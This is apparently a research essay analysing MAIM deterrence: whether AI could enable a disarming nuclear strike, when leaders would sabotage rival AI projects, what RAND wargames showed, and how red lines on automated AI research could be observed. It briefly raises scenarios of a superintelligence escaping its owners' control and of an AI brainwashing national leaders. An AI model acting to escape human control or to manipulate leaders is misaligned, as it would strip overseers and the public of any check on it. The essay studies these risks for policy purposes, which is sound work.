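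Hacking would probably delay retaliation without disarming the victim, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored its communications. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. Governments have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open if he or she concluded that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically.

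### How many warheads get through

Suppose a country has 200 warheads. A first strike destroys a share *k* of them, the country fires the rest, and the attacker's defence intercepts a share *i* of those. The average number that arrive is

200 × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *i*).

If the strike destroys 90 percent, 20 warheads survive. If the defence then stops 90 percent of those, two arrive.

| Share destroyed first | No defence | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
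|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Even if an average of only 0.2 warheads gets through, a city might still be destroyed. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, an attacker that destroys 99 percent of the arsenal and intercepts 90 percent of the rest has about an 18 percent chance of being hit by at least one warhead. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping untouched, it would need to destroy about 97.7 percent of the arsenal and intercept the same share of the rest. For a 99 percent chance, both shares would have to be about 99.3 percent. If the defence could stop only half of the incoming warheads, the first strike would have to destroy about 99.9 percent of the arsenal to give the attacker a 90 percent chance.

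In practice, warheads survive or are destroyed in groups. If the 200 warheads are spread over ten submarines and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, the attack would destroy 95 percent of the warheads on average, but the chance of sinking all ten submarines is only about 60 percent. Each submarine that escapes leaves 20 warheads intact. One large submarine could carry as many as 200, the whole arsenal in this example. A mistake in the tracking software might also let several submarines escape at once.

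No one could rehearse the attack either. Fearon stresses that it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps working together the first time, so even a very good AI would have trouble reliably estimating the chance of success. A president who was told the chance was 99 percent would have to trust an untested estimate.

AI could change the nuclear balance well before it made retaliation impossible, if reducing the damage from retaliation counts as success. American governments have long pursued this goal, called damage limitation, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Many academic strategists, however, think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States.

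Small arsenals are more vulnerable than large ones, as in Schelling's missile duel. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the warheads and defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, two would get through from an arsenal of 200 and 20 from an arsenal of 2,000. So premise 1 is more plausible for a country like North Korea than for Russia, though such a country could narrow the difference by building more warheads.

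### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale bases his case on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of adding it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if the side leading in AI used it to do most of its engineering, that side's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same. The leader could then afford radar satellites to search the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

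He supports this with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 percent. Most of that work is thinking and paperwork, which AI might do cheaply. The remaining 31 to 51 percent paid for building and launching the rockets.

These figures do not quite support the conclusion. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies' costs would fall two- or threefold. For the tenfold fall that Pimpale considers possible, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. In support of this, he points out that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold fall would only bring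 the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning defence, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold fall, and decoys would put the defender at a further disadvantage.

Pimpale may still be right about the direction of change. Cheaper satellites and drones would help an attacker most with weapons that are expensive to find. More accurate missiles would also let the attacker use smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. A leader might find such a strike easier to order, though the estimate excludes deaths from any retaliation that got through.

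Warnings of this kind are older than today's AI. Two leading scholars argued in 2006, and again in 2023, that the age of MAD was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. They could still be right, since nobody has tried a disarming strike, but their record is a reason for caution about similar predictions for the mid-2030s.

### Hiding and finding

Those who hope AI will expose hidden weapons assume that it helps seekers more than hiders. RAND researchers Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog reported that they thought AI might add to the fog of war by directing swarms of decoys. They also considered how AI might affect the contests between quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence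 and defence. They advised the American military to use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.)

Edward Geist, one of the seven, had developed this idea earlier. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), which War on the Rocks first published, describes "fog of war machines", software that plans deceptions automatically. A program needs genuine examples to learn to spot fakes. The hider can keep those examples scarce, and can also add signs of fakery to its real radio traffic to make it look false.

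Geist also argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. Many problems that are intractable in theory have good approximate solutions, and navies have sunk submarines without perfect ones. But a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation, so Geist's argument is stronger here than for most military tasks.

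The RAND study is preliminary and covers warfare in general, so it does not settle whether submarines will stay hidden. The optimistic literature is also less independent than it looks, since Fearon and Lalwani both rely on Geist. Better evidence comes from the asymmetry in the worked example, where a hider needs only a few of its weapons to survive but a seeker has to find nearly all of them at the same time.

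The largest remaining uncertainty is about inventions that nobody has thought of. Fearon argues that people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may imagine AI having any power that physics allows. He admits he has no good defence against an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though nuclear weapons would hardly be the main worry then. Ruling out such speculation is fair for planning, but a superintelligence might still discover a kind of sensor that today's physicists have missed.

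Fearon's argument also doesn't address the other danger in premise 1, that the leader loses control of its superintelligence, and he says he has no considered view on it. A threat to bomb cities might not deter an AI that nobody controlled.

### Whether the leap would be sudden

Nuclear states have adapted to new threats before, building quieter submarines when sonar improved and better decoys when radar improved. Winter-Levy argues that the effect of AI depends on whether a state can turn it into military advantage faster than its rivals can respond.

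Those who expect a sudden leap think fully automated research would widen a short lead, since each new AI would speed up work on the next. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think that a small American lead could grow this way, but that it is far from clear whether even a large one would bring decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could become able to disarm its rivals in two to five years. This is fast for an arms programme but would leave rivals time to build decoys.

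Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly. Even his definition of superintelligence allows for unevenness, since it describes AI that does thousands of tasks as well as people but only some of them dramatically better. AI might become superb at sorting satellite images years before it made interceptors cheap. Mobile launchers would then be at risk while submarines were still safe, which would give the states that own the launchers a warning.

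The dispute is partly about how AI will develop. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts people who see AI as a "normal technology", spreading slowly through institutions as electricity did, with people who expect increasingly autonomous and perhaps superhuman systems. But military power could change gradually even if AI advances quickly. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that what matters for reducing nuclear risk is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and that they absorb it slowly. A brilliant design for an underwater drone, for example, still needs a factory, trained crews and thousands of small decisions about how to use it.

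That reasoning is convincing for anything an attacker would have to build, such as satellites or networks of ocean sensors, because rivals could watch the deployment and would have years to respond. It is less convincing for software that reads data a state already collects. Winter-Levy noted that such software could improve overnight with no sign visible from outside, and the United States might suddenly know where most of China's launchers were without China realising it. A dangerous gap like this is possible, but it would expose only part of the arsenal. Similarly, between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviets were slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all.

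A lead in AI might also not last, because rivals can steal models. Patell and Guest define decisive strategic advantage as one that a state could sustain indefinitely, which would be hard to do if a rival could copy its best model. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and if the leader improved its models every few weeks, the stolen one would soon be out of date. Theft would therefore help rivals more against a gradual lead than a sudden one. The weak security that MAIM calls for would make theft easier, so the lead that rivals fear would be less likely to last.

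The sudden-leap view deserves some weight, but mostly as a view about AI. To turn a leap in AI into a disarming strike, a country would still have to manufacture and deploy equipment, and use it almost perfectly the first time. That makes the nuclear form of premise 1 doubtful for large arsenals, at least for the next decade. After that, forecasts about submarines disagree too much to support confidence either way.

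### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state can act on premise 1 even if it is false. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a government which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it must strike first. Even a government that sees only a 10 percent chance of losing its deterrent has a reason to prepare, because it may not get a second opportunity.

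Most of the available precautions carry dangers of their own. Suppose the country with 200 warheads fears that a first strike would destroy 90 percent of them and that missile defences would stop 90 percent of the rest. It could build 800 more, so that ten would get through instead of two, but its rival would then face a thousand warheads and could not be sure that they were only for retaliation. It could also adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack. This would keep its missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it would make a false alarm like the one in 1983 far more dangerous.

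Other precautions raise the risk of accidents. A government afraid of cyberattack might let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, and mobile launchers are more likely to crash at higher speeds. Pimpale expects governments to start making such changes before anyone has completed the satellites or interceptors that would justify them. Rivals might also attack one another's satellites, AI projects or chip supplies.

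Fear of what missile defences might become can apparently help prompt a state to develop new weapons. American missile defences could not have stopped the Russian arsenal, but Fearon writes that Russian worries about them, and about the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, seem to have contributed to the development of the Poseidon torpedo. There are now fewer agreements to contain such fears. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Perry World House notes.

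According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute, anyone racing to AGI faces a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, other countries will take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to retaliate, and everyone will be less safe no matter who wins. Leaders who describe AI as a decisive weapon increase the danger in both cases, because their rivals cannot tell whether the claim is true and it is easiest to respond before they find out.

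## What leaders must believe before they act

Premise 2 of MAIM is that leaders will believe a rival's AI endangers their country while they can still stop it. How strongly leaders must believe in a danger before they act depends on the downsides of the step they are considering and how likely it is to work. For some steps, a modest suspicion is enough. It is therefore only partly right to object that no president would attack another country's data centres, take over a domestic AI company or halt AI development over a danger that he or she only half believes in.

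### How much belief an action needs

Let *b* be the leader's credence in the danger, which means the probability that he or she gives it. Let *q* be the chance that acting averts the danger, *D* the loss averted, and *C* the expected cost of acting. (In the earlier inequality *D* stood for the damage from retaliation. That damage is now part of *C*.) A leader who weighs these things consistently acts if

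*b* × *q* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose *D* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. The leader then acts only if *b* exceeds 0.4. A leader who gave the danger a 45 percent chance would therefore act despite believing there was probably no danger.

Most of the cost of attacking a nuclear power comes from the risk of war. If a *C* of 20 represents a 5 percent chance of a war that would cost 400, doubling that chance raises *C* to 40, and *b* must exceed 0.8. Once the chance of war reaches 12.5 percent, even a leader certain of the danger would hold back.

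The other drastic steps have different downsides. The numbers below are invented, with *D* at 100 throughout, but they show how much the belief leaders need before acting can vary.

| Action | Chance it works (*q*) | Expected cost (*C*) | Belief needed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a rival's project | 0.5 | 20 | Above 0.4 |
| Take over a domestic firm | 0.3 | 6 | Above 0.2 |
| Halt development alone | 0.2 | 30 | No belief is strong enough |
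| Halt together with the rival | 0.8 | 20 | Above 0.25 |

A government needs less conviction to seize one of its own companies than to order a missile strike, because a seizure risks lawsuits, resignations and lost research but not nuclear war. Even a leader with no doubts about the danger might refuse to halt alone, because the country would give up a great deal and the rival might build the dangerous system anyway. Leaders might accept a joint halt on fairly weak evidence if inspectors could confirm that the rival had stopped too.

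The single letter *b* also covers two different beliefs. A leader may fear that a rival will win the race, or that somebody, possibly at home, will lose control of the AI. Halting development at home lowers the risk of losing control there but makes the rival more likely to win. A government might take over a company for either reason, to speed it up or to shut it down. Knowing that a president takes AI seriously is therefore little help in predicting what he or she would do.

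Real leaders do not multiply probabilities. They may also care more about a disaster they caused than about one they failed to prevent, which would raise *C* for an attack and make them more cautious than the rule implies. Even a leader who is sure of the danger may hold back if they doubt the attack would work.

### What waiting gains and loses

A leader can also wait, which may bring better evidence about the danger but gives the rival time to protect or finish its project.

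For a leader with *b* at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, attacking today has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 5. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger was real, the leader could attack, and lose the 20, only if it was. If *q* had fallen to 0.4 by then, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (40 − 20), or 10, so waiting would be better. If *q* had fallen to 0.25, waiting would be worth only 2.5, so attacking at once would be better. The two choices are equally good when *q* falls to 0.3.

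A leader with *b* at 0.9 has less to learn, and attacking today is worth 25, so waiting is better only if *q* stays above about 0.48. Doubt often postpones an attack without ruling it out. A leader with *b* at 0.3 would lose by attacking today, but might still attack next year if the evidence arrived in time.

All this assumes that waiting brings clear evidence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, in which states misjudge what their rivals have. She argues that a faster and more open race could be more stable because governments would share expectations sooner. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the danger is speed, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The arithmetic of waiting gives some support to both views, since speed shortens the period of confusion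 but also leaves less time to act on what a government learns.

Nobody knows how long rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for them to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would have months to years under most projections. Karl Mueller, who defines AGI as AI that can improve itself and do a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people, does not expect it before the 2030s. He thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it.

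A doubtful leader can wait if Mueller's timetable is right, but has to decide before the evidence arrives if Abecassis's is. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might deter leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is.

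### When a rival's AI would be worth attacking

The most developed account of these choices comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, and they ask what leaders would do if they expected it to change the balance of power. The later version of their paper, as quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, names four variables:

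- the kind of power shift that leaders expect;
- how well the available preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The first variable concerns how large the loss would be, how soon it would come and whether it would last. The second and third correspond to *q* and *C*. The fourth matters because a stronger neighbour is not necessarily a threat. Burdette and Demelash count both war and excessive demands by a newly stronger rival as conflict. Britain did not attack the United States when the United States was overtaking it, and a leader who expected a rival to behave tolerably with superintelligence would have a low *b* however fast the technology advanced.

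Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the advantage of getting there first to last. Even then, leaders might attack only if they also believed that force would work and would not start a general war that ruined them anyway.

That is a demanding set of beliefs. A leader might accept that AGI will make a rival much richer but expect to copy it within a year. Another might expect a lasting military gap but agree with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still prevent an invasion. *D* is smaller for that second leader, who would therefore need to be more confident before acting.

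Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. Their judgement comes from reasoning about incentives in three scenarios, not from measured frequencies. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions add that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly.

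The decision rule suggests why this might be so. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so its leaders can more easily believe that a second one would be dangerous. Their AGI might also help them attack more effectively and defend against retaliation, which would raise *q* and lower *C*. The state that is behind has to guess at all of this, and its attack might only delay the state that is ahead.

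This is awkward for MAIM, which relies mainly on trailing states to sabotage the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader is more likely to sabotage its pursuers than they are to sabotage it, and its sabotage would help create the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

China might also see the danger and still prefer not to attack. Delaney argues that analysts should treat China as a competent actor that will track American AI closely. But Mueller points out that Beijing could choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies develop the technology first and then using it better than they do. It would then want to steal American research, and sabotage would damage what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory.

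### What players did in RAND's exercises

Nobody can observe a leader facing this decision, so RAND has asked people to rehearse it. Its Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior group of the US National Security Council. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players discuss options from their staffs and recommend a course to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. Each run lasted two hours, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

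*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the first scenario that RAND wrote up, after six runs of the game. Players first heard from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold which it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

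The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. The 12-month deadline assumed that the technology was close, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies, but the company in the scenario had asked for help, so the game did not test whether officials would seize a firm that resisted.

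Players who thought the first-mover advantage was real favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of the advantage also influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Because players defined AGI differently, they disagreed about how much time was left to respond.

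The players also split according to the two beliefs. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China.

These results agree with Burdette and Demelash, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Predd and colleagues report what players said and recommended, and people who already want an aggressive policy may exaggerate the danger to justify it. The players were also advising an imaginary president after only two hours of discussion. They would not be held responsible for a war, and they had to accept the crisis as given. Girven himself says the purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

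The exercises are more useful as a list of questions that real officials would have to answer. They also show that a frightening report about China need not lead straight to talk of sabotage. Players often proposed speeding up their own side's AI development through more investment, looser energy regulation and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A real government would probably try these measures first too, since they cost less than an attack and please its own companies. But they would also confirm to the rival that it was in a race.

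### The danger of convincing leaders

If belief in AI's power makes attack more likely, people who urge leaders to take AI seriously may be making the world more dangerous. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes this as a trap. Advisers can tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, or they can say little and hope that it will bring stability when it arrives. In the first numerical example, a briefing that raised *b* from 0.3 to 0.5 would take a leader past the threshold for an attack.

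Silence isn't really an option, though, because the heads of AI companies already make these claims in public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which is almost exactly the belief that Burdette and Demelash find most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him to show that states can't base their security on the hope that he is wrong. Foreign governments can read the same sentence, and those that can't check it independently may take it at face value or dismiss it as advertising.

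Keeping leaders ignorant could also make a later crisis worse. They would first hear of the danger when a rival seemed close to success, and they would have little time to check the claim and a strong reason to act before the rival succeeded.

Advisers can still choose what to explain. They could tell leaders that AI may spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, if that is what the evidence suggests. A state that expects time to catch up has less reason to attack. They could also explain the risk of losing control of AI, which was associated in Two Moonshots with interest in an entente. This will not always calm leaders, because one who thinks a rival's laboratory is about to lose control of a superintelligence has another reason to attack it. Fear of losing control favours restraint mainly when the leader believes that the rival shares it and that each side could check what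 the other was doing.

So the dilemma is real but narrower than it appears. The most dangerous message is that the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the rest, and advisers should be especially careful to say how uncertain that is.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have mostly described AI as a competition. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Vice President Vance spoke at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Kevin Frazier, hosting a Lawfare podcast, took his message to be that the United States was racing ahead. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

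Premise 2 requires a stronger belief than this. A government can want to win a race for markets and prestige without thinking that coming second would mean the end of the country. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the plan mentions China only twice, and never in connection with China's political goals. It also says that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasised the economic side of the Chinese challenge. The institute thinks Washington has been too slow to recognise Beijing's aims and wants a tougher policy, so it has a motive to find these documents weak. Officials may also say more in classified papers. Even so, leaders who thought a Chinese superintelligence threatened national survival would probably have written a different strategy.

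Congress has heard the stronger claim from Jim Mitre of RAND, who told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mitre described this only as a possibility, and the senators who heard him did not necessarily believe it.

Fewer American politicians have addressed the risk of losing control of AI. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting of experts and policymakers that included two Democratic members of the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, neither of whom can order an attack or a halt. The participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, though they were unsure when, and the idea of AGI is contested. They also discussed how the government could prepare for a loss of control.

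In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks that China had not faced before, and he called for early warning and emergency response. In November 2024 he and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers only one use of AI and does not show that either man expected a superintelligence to escape human control.

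In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Three months later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The dialogue sets no limits, but it suggests that both governments see some shared danger.

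The more leaders give up in an agreement to reduce the danger from AI, the more the agreement reveals about their beliefs. A hotline and a few meetings require almost no sacrifice, so a leader who gave the danger a 2 percent chance might agree to them. A joint halt to AI development would be much better evidence that leaders believe in the danger. But leaders who don't agree to a halt might also be convinced of the danger and doubt that the other side would keep its word.

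An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The public record contains much stronger evidence that they fear falling behind than that they both see extreme danger. Leaders may, however, hide their alarm to avoid provoking a rival, or exaggerate it to win money for their own programmes.

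Leaders' beliefs could also change quickly. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they care about. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, and Barack Obama was trying to pull back from the Middle East when the Arab Spring began. A serious AI accident or a sudden Chinese breakthrough could have a similar effect. The official statements up to late 2026 are therefore better evidence of what leaders would do now than of what they would do in such a crisis.

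### Preparing for sabotage without believing in it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spies and cyber commands will prepare to disrupt a rival's AI even when the stakes are low, in which case leaders' beliefs matter less. They add that many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too.

The decision rule supports preparation. Suppose secretly gaining access to a rival's network means a loss of 1 unit but, if the danger is real, gives a 50 percent chance of averting a loss of 100. It is then worth doing if leaders think the danger is more than 2 percent likely to be real. An intelligence agency might do it without believing in superintelligence at all, because the network belongs to a rival.

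Preparation also makes later action easier. Suppose existing access raises the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.7, and a covert cyberattack has an expected loss of 7 instead of 20. A leader would then need a credence of only 0.1 to act. An adviser could present the operation as a modest step the agency was ready to take, and a president who had never thought much about AI might approve it.

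This is the best defence of premise 2, but it applies only to low-risk, covert action. A leader would have to personally decide on a missile strike against a nuclear power, and would need much stronger belief to do so, because preparation by spies can't remove the risk of war. Secret preparation also does little for deterrence, because a government can't be deterred by sabotage it doesn't know about. A rival that revealed its access to make the threat believable would probably lose that access.

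## Red lines, observation and attribution

Premise 3 of MAIM is that rivals will be able to see a dangerous AI project. They would have to spot it in time and distinguish it from harmless projects that use the same chips and the same kinds of staff. They would also need a red line, an act that a state has said or implied it will answer with force or sabotage. A missile launch makes a good red line because it happens at a particular moment, gives off heat that satellites can detect, and has few innocent explanations when hundreds of missiles go up together.

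AI progress rarely produces a moment like that. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares it to "salami slicing", in which a state takes what it wants in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis. For example, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February, an average rise of about four percentage points a month. A Chinese leader would probably not risk a war over a rise from, say, 14 percent to 18.

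### Three places to draw the line

A rival could draw the line at the amount of computing used to train a model, at what the model can do in tests, or at fully automated AI research. A useful line has to be visible from outside and come early enough to leave time to respond before the danger arrives.

| Candidate line | Can a rival see it? | Does it come before the danger? | Is there time to respond? |
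|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from data centres and chip supplies | Usually, but better algorithms weaken it | Probably, since large data centres take a long time to build |
| Measured capability | Only if the developer shares honest results | Not reliably, since models can improve after testing | It depends on how early the test gives warning |
| Fully automated AI research | Hardly at all without access to the project | Yes, but perhaps only just | Disputed: days or weeks, or months to years |

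Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. A developer can therefore reach the same total with 100,000 chips in three months or with 25,000 in a year, and the smaller data centre would look much less alarming in satellite images. A red line based on compute also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 100 units would have to fall to 25 after two years to rule out models of the same ability.

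Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but MIRI points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Further training, or new software that lets the model use tools, can also add abilities after the test. Progress also tends to be general, so a company that builds a better commercial programming assistant ends up with a model that is better at AI research too. A red line strict enough to prevent the gain in research ability would also block the commercial product.

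Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer to draw the red line at fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disrupting a huge fleet of AIs doing such research would clearly be warranted. MIRI objects that the "breakout" distance, the gap between a permitted activity and the forbidden result, would be very short. The same agents in the same building could write commercial software one day and do AI research the next.

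Even the developers have trouble saying how close they are. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Three months later, Claude led only 26 percent of research, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

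So AI writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the work, and neither company has crossed the line if "fully automated" means that no people are involved. All these figures come from the companies, which have reasons to impress investors and reassure regulators. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside whether a company had crossed the line, when even the companies can't measure their own automation consistently.

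MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these far more easily and would have plenty of time to respond. But both countries already have such data centres, so the threat would have to make them give up something they have, which is compellence rather than deterrence. A line this early would also forbid a great deal of harmless AI. MIRI accepts that some benefits would arrive later, but it wants a halt anyway, so the delay matters less to it than to a government that wants economic growth.

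### Speed and deliberately vague lines

Abecassis's objection that automated research may be too fast to stop matters because a government needs time to respond after a rival crosses a red line. If its spies need four weeks to notice, its analysts three to confirm, and its leaders and hackers two to decide and act, the response takes nine weeks. That is fast enough if the research takes six months, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect, but too slow if it takes two weeks.

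Nobody has run fully automated research, so neither side can settle this from experience. As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that better transparency would let states agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. That is sensible, but it relies on inspections that no government has yet accepted.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts similarly enforce words like "reasonable" without an exact definition. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some red lines would be too vague to shape a rival's behaviour, such as a threat to sabotage anyone who reaches "AGI".

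A vague red line can deter a state in some conditions, as a simple model shows. Suppose a state gains 1 unit for each additional percent of its AI research that it automates, and would lose 30 units if a rival sabotaged it. It knows only that the rival's red line is somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, with every point equally likely. If the rival is certain to notice a crossing, moving from 40 to 41 percent carries a 1 in 40 chance of sabotage. The expected loss is 0.75 units, which is less than the 1 unit gained, so the state goes ahead. At 50 percent, the chance for the next point has risen to 1 in 30. The expected loss now equals the gain, so the state stops there.

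Now suppose the rival has only an even chance of noticing when the state crosses the line. If the state reaches 60 percent without being sabotaged, it may have already crossed unnoticed. The chance that its next step triggers sabotage never rises above about 2.4 percent, so the state never stops. In this example, the vague line deters well unless the rival's observation is poor.

The comparison with cyberattacks is weak for the same reason. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if they disagreed about whether it justified war. In MIRI's own example of deliberate ambiguity, American policy on Taiwan, Washington leaves its response unclear, but the implicit trigger is a large-scale Chinese attack, which nobody could miss either. With automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened. The word "reasonable" works in law because a judge decides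 afterwards what it means, but the United States and China have no judge to settle their disagreements.

### What a rival can and cannot observe

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns of two kinds of error. In a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, they miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first.

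If secret bids for superintelligence were rare, many alarms would be false even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China is making a bid, and their agencies would raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 percent. That exceeds the 40 percent at which the leader in the earlier example would attack, yet one such attack in three would hit a harmless project. If officials had started at 2 percent, the same alarm would raise the chance of a real bid to only about 27 percent.

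Arnold gives four reasons to expect errors. The first is that chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and none of them needs a new building. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. (Their surprise is suggestive rather than conclusive, since analysts may have seen it coming without getting anyone's attention.)

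Speed is another reason. If a breakthrough could arrive before anyone detected it, each government has to worry that it might have missed one. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so considers attacking first. Schelling's two gunfighters face the same problem, except that here neither side can tell whether the other has the weapon.

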